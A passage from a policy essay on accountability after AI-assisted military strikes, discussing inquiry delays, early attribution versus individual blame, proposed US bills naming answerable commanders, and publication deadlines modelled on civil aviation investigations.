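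Delay also weakens deterrence. A commander tempted to set aside a warning about old data will give little weight to a reprimand that might arrive in three years, when she may have retired or been promoted. A sanction that stays secret, as in the *Gettysburg* case, can deter only those who hear about it.

The most serious consequence of delay may be that nobody corrects the fault in time. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, and less than two weeks later another battery shot down an American F/A-18. The British findings took about 14 months, too late to save the F/A-18's pilot. An immediate warning to every battery that the identification system was misreading friendly aircraft might have saved the pilot, and it would not have required any finding about who was at fault.

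Assigning blame quickly also has dangers. The first official statements about Kunduz and Kabul were wrong, and so, it seems, was the early claim that Claude had picked out the school. An inquiry that had to name a culprit within a month would often name the person whose part was easiest to prove, probably the operator.

### Answering before anyone is blamed

Much of this harm is avoidable, because some kinds of responsibility can be settled before others. A government knows within days whether its own forces fired, which is enough to attribute the strike to the state and oblige someone to explain it. Deciding whether any person deserves punishment can wait for evidence and a fair hearing. Malik and colleagues base their proposal for autonomous cyber weapons on this separation. An oversight body would publish a finding about a decision, and this finding would deliberately not be a condition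 for criminal liability, so that the public need not wait for a prosecution.

After the Kunduz strike, Obama apologised on the fourth day, Campbell gave an explanation after 53 days, and the disciplinary results came five months later. The early apology does not appear to have prejudiced anyone's case, which suggests that a government can apologise before it settles individual blame.

Attributing an attack to a state does not establish that the state broke the law, and evidence about precautions may take months to collect. Compensation can take even longer. The United States accepted on the first day that the *Vincennes* had shot down the Iranian airliner, but did not agree until 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, and it did so without admitting legal liability. A quick apology may also reduce the pressure to find out who was at fault. The inquiry should therefore continue after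 the first explanation, but this does not justify silence in the meantime, since an official can say "we fired, and we do not yet know why" without harming any defendant.

### Naming the answerable person in advance

Several members of the U.S. Congress want the armed forces to decide who will be accountable for a strike before it happens. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would require a "designated commander" to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. The armed forces would have to record the targeting data, the "decision logic" and the operators' actions in enough detail for a later review. The bill would also require a new review if changes to a system's algorithms or intended targets made it materially different from the version officials had approved.

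This would help from the first day after a mistake, because an organisation can otherwise spend weeks deciding whose mistake it was. But the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. In a war like the one with Iran, that could be the same admiral for thousands of strikes. The bill requires this officer to "exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force", which nobody can do for a new target every few minutes. The wording about classes of engagements makes the duty manageable, but it also lets the commander approve a whole campaign with one signature.

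Decision-support software may also fall outside the bill, which covers weapon systems that use AI to recommend or engage targets. A lawyer could argue that this excludes Maven, because it recommends targets but is not a weapon, as well as the Tomahawk, a weapon that makes no recommendations.

A bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, would identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. This is closer to how responsibility is actually divided, because it could separate the major from the headquarters that set her deadline. For the law's first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports. If staff recorded the results, they would accumulate the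 verified cases that the error-rate test needs. But a non-AI source may not be independent. The outdated record at Minab came from such a source and would have confirmed the mistake.

The House bill exempts missile defence, which makes sense because nobody can approve each shot at an incoming missile. It could still require a record of who switched on the automatic mode.

No statute can settle culpability by designating a commander. Like the general who signs a "blank cheque", the designated commander takes on a duty to explain, but a prosecutor would still have to prove what she knew.

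### Deadlines for publication

The Minab inquiry is a good test of deadlines that carry no penalty. On March 10 a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA (2026). On May 19 Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). On June 17 President Trump said the report might be ready that day. In July more than two dozen senators asked for the findings within a week and demanded a plan to prevent another such strike, in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). Kaine asked for answers to his questions by August 14, and Representative Jason Crow set a deadline of October 26. The election that was supposedly holding up the report took place on November 3.

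Senators have also tried to apply financial pressure. Their draft of the annual defence bill would stop the defence secretary's office from spending more than 25% of its travel budget until it had dealt with several overdue items, including the Minab investigation, according to NTD's *Senators Seek to Tie Hegseth’s Travel Funding*. Lawmakers have restricted funds in this way before. The restriction gives officials a reason to finish, but the draft asks for "unredacted civilian harm investigations" to go to Congress, the Associated Press (2026) reports. The Pentagon could therefore comply by giving Congress a classified document, which families in Minab would not be able to read.

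Civil aviation offers a better model. Under International Civil Aviation Organization rules, investigators of a serious crash send out a preliminary report within 30 days. They should publish the final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise a progress statement on each anniversary. The investigation is meant only to prevent accidents, and other proceedings deal with blame. By this standard, the Pentagon would have had to give a preliminary account of Minab by March 30, 2026, but would have until February 28, 2027 for the final report. Its worst failure is therefore not giving the preliminary account, which would have needed no findings about any individual.

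War is harder to investigate than a crash, and publishing some facts would help an enemy. A workable rule might require a public statement within 30 days on who fired and what kind of information the decision was based on. A redacted report could follow within a year, with a named official publicly explaining any further delay. There should be no fixed deadline for finding whether the system was defective, because the 790 verified cases needed may not be available by a set date. The force could instead publish how many cases it had verified so far and how it chose them.

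According to Just Security, the current Senate proposals do not cover reviews or investigations after a strike, and offer little guidance on what information a force must keep to reconstruct a decision. The Senate's defence bill would create a repository of AI failures. This could speed up the search for defects if it also recorded correct outputs, which are needed to calculate an error rate.

Congress can also ask better questions. On November 2, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Senator Kaine's office had already asked what formal procedures let analysts report doubts about a target, and what review follows when they do. Officials can answer those questions without waiting for the Minab report or explaining a model's weights. Lawmakers could also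 ask how many of the targets that software recommended in Iran anyone has checked since, and whether the checkers chose them at random. Those questions are just as easy to answer.
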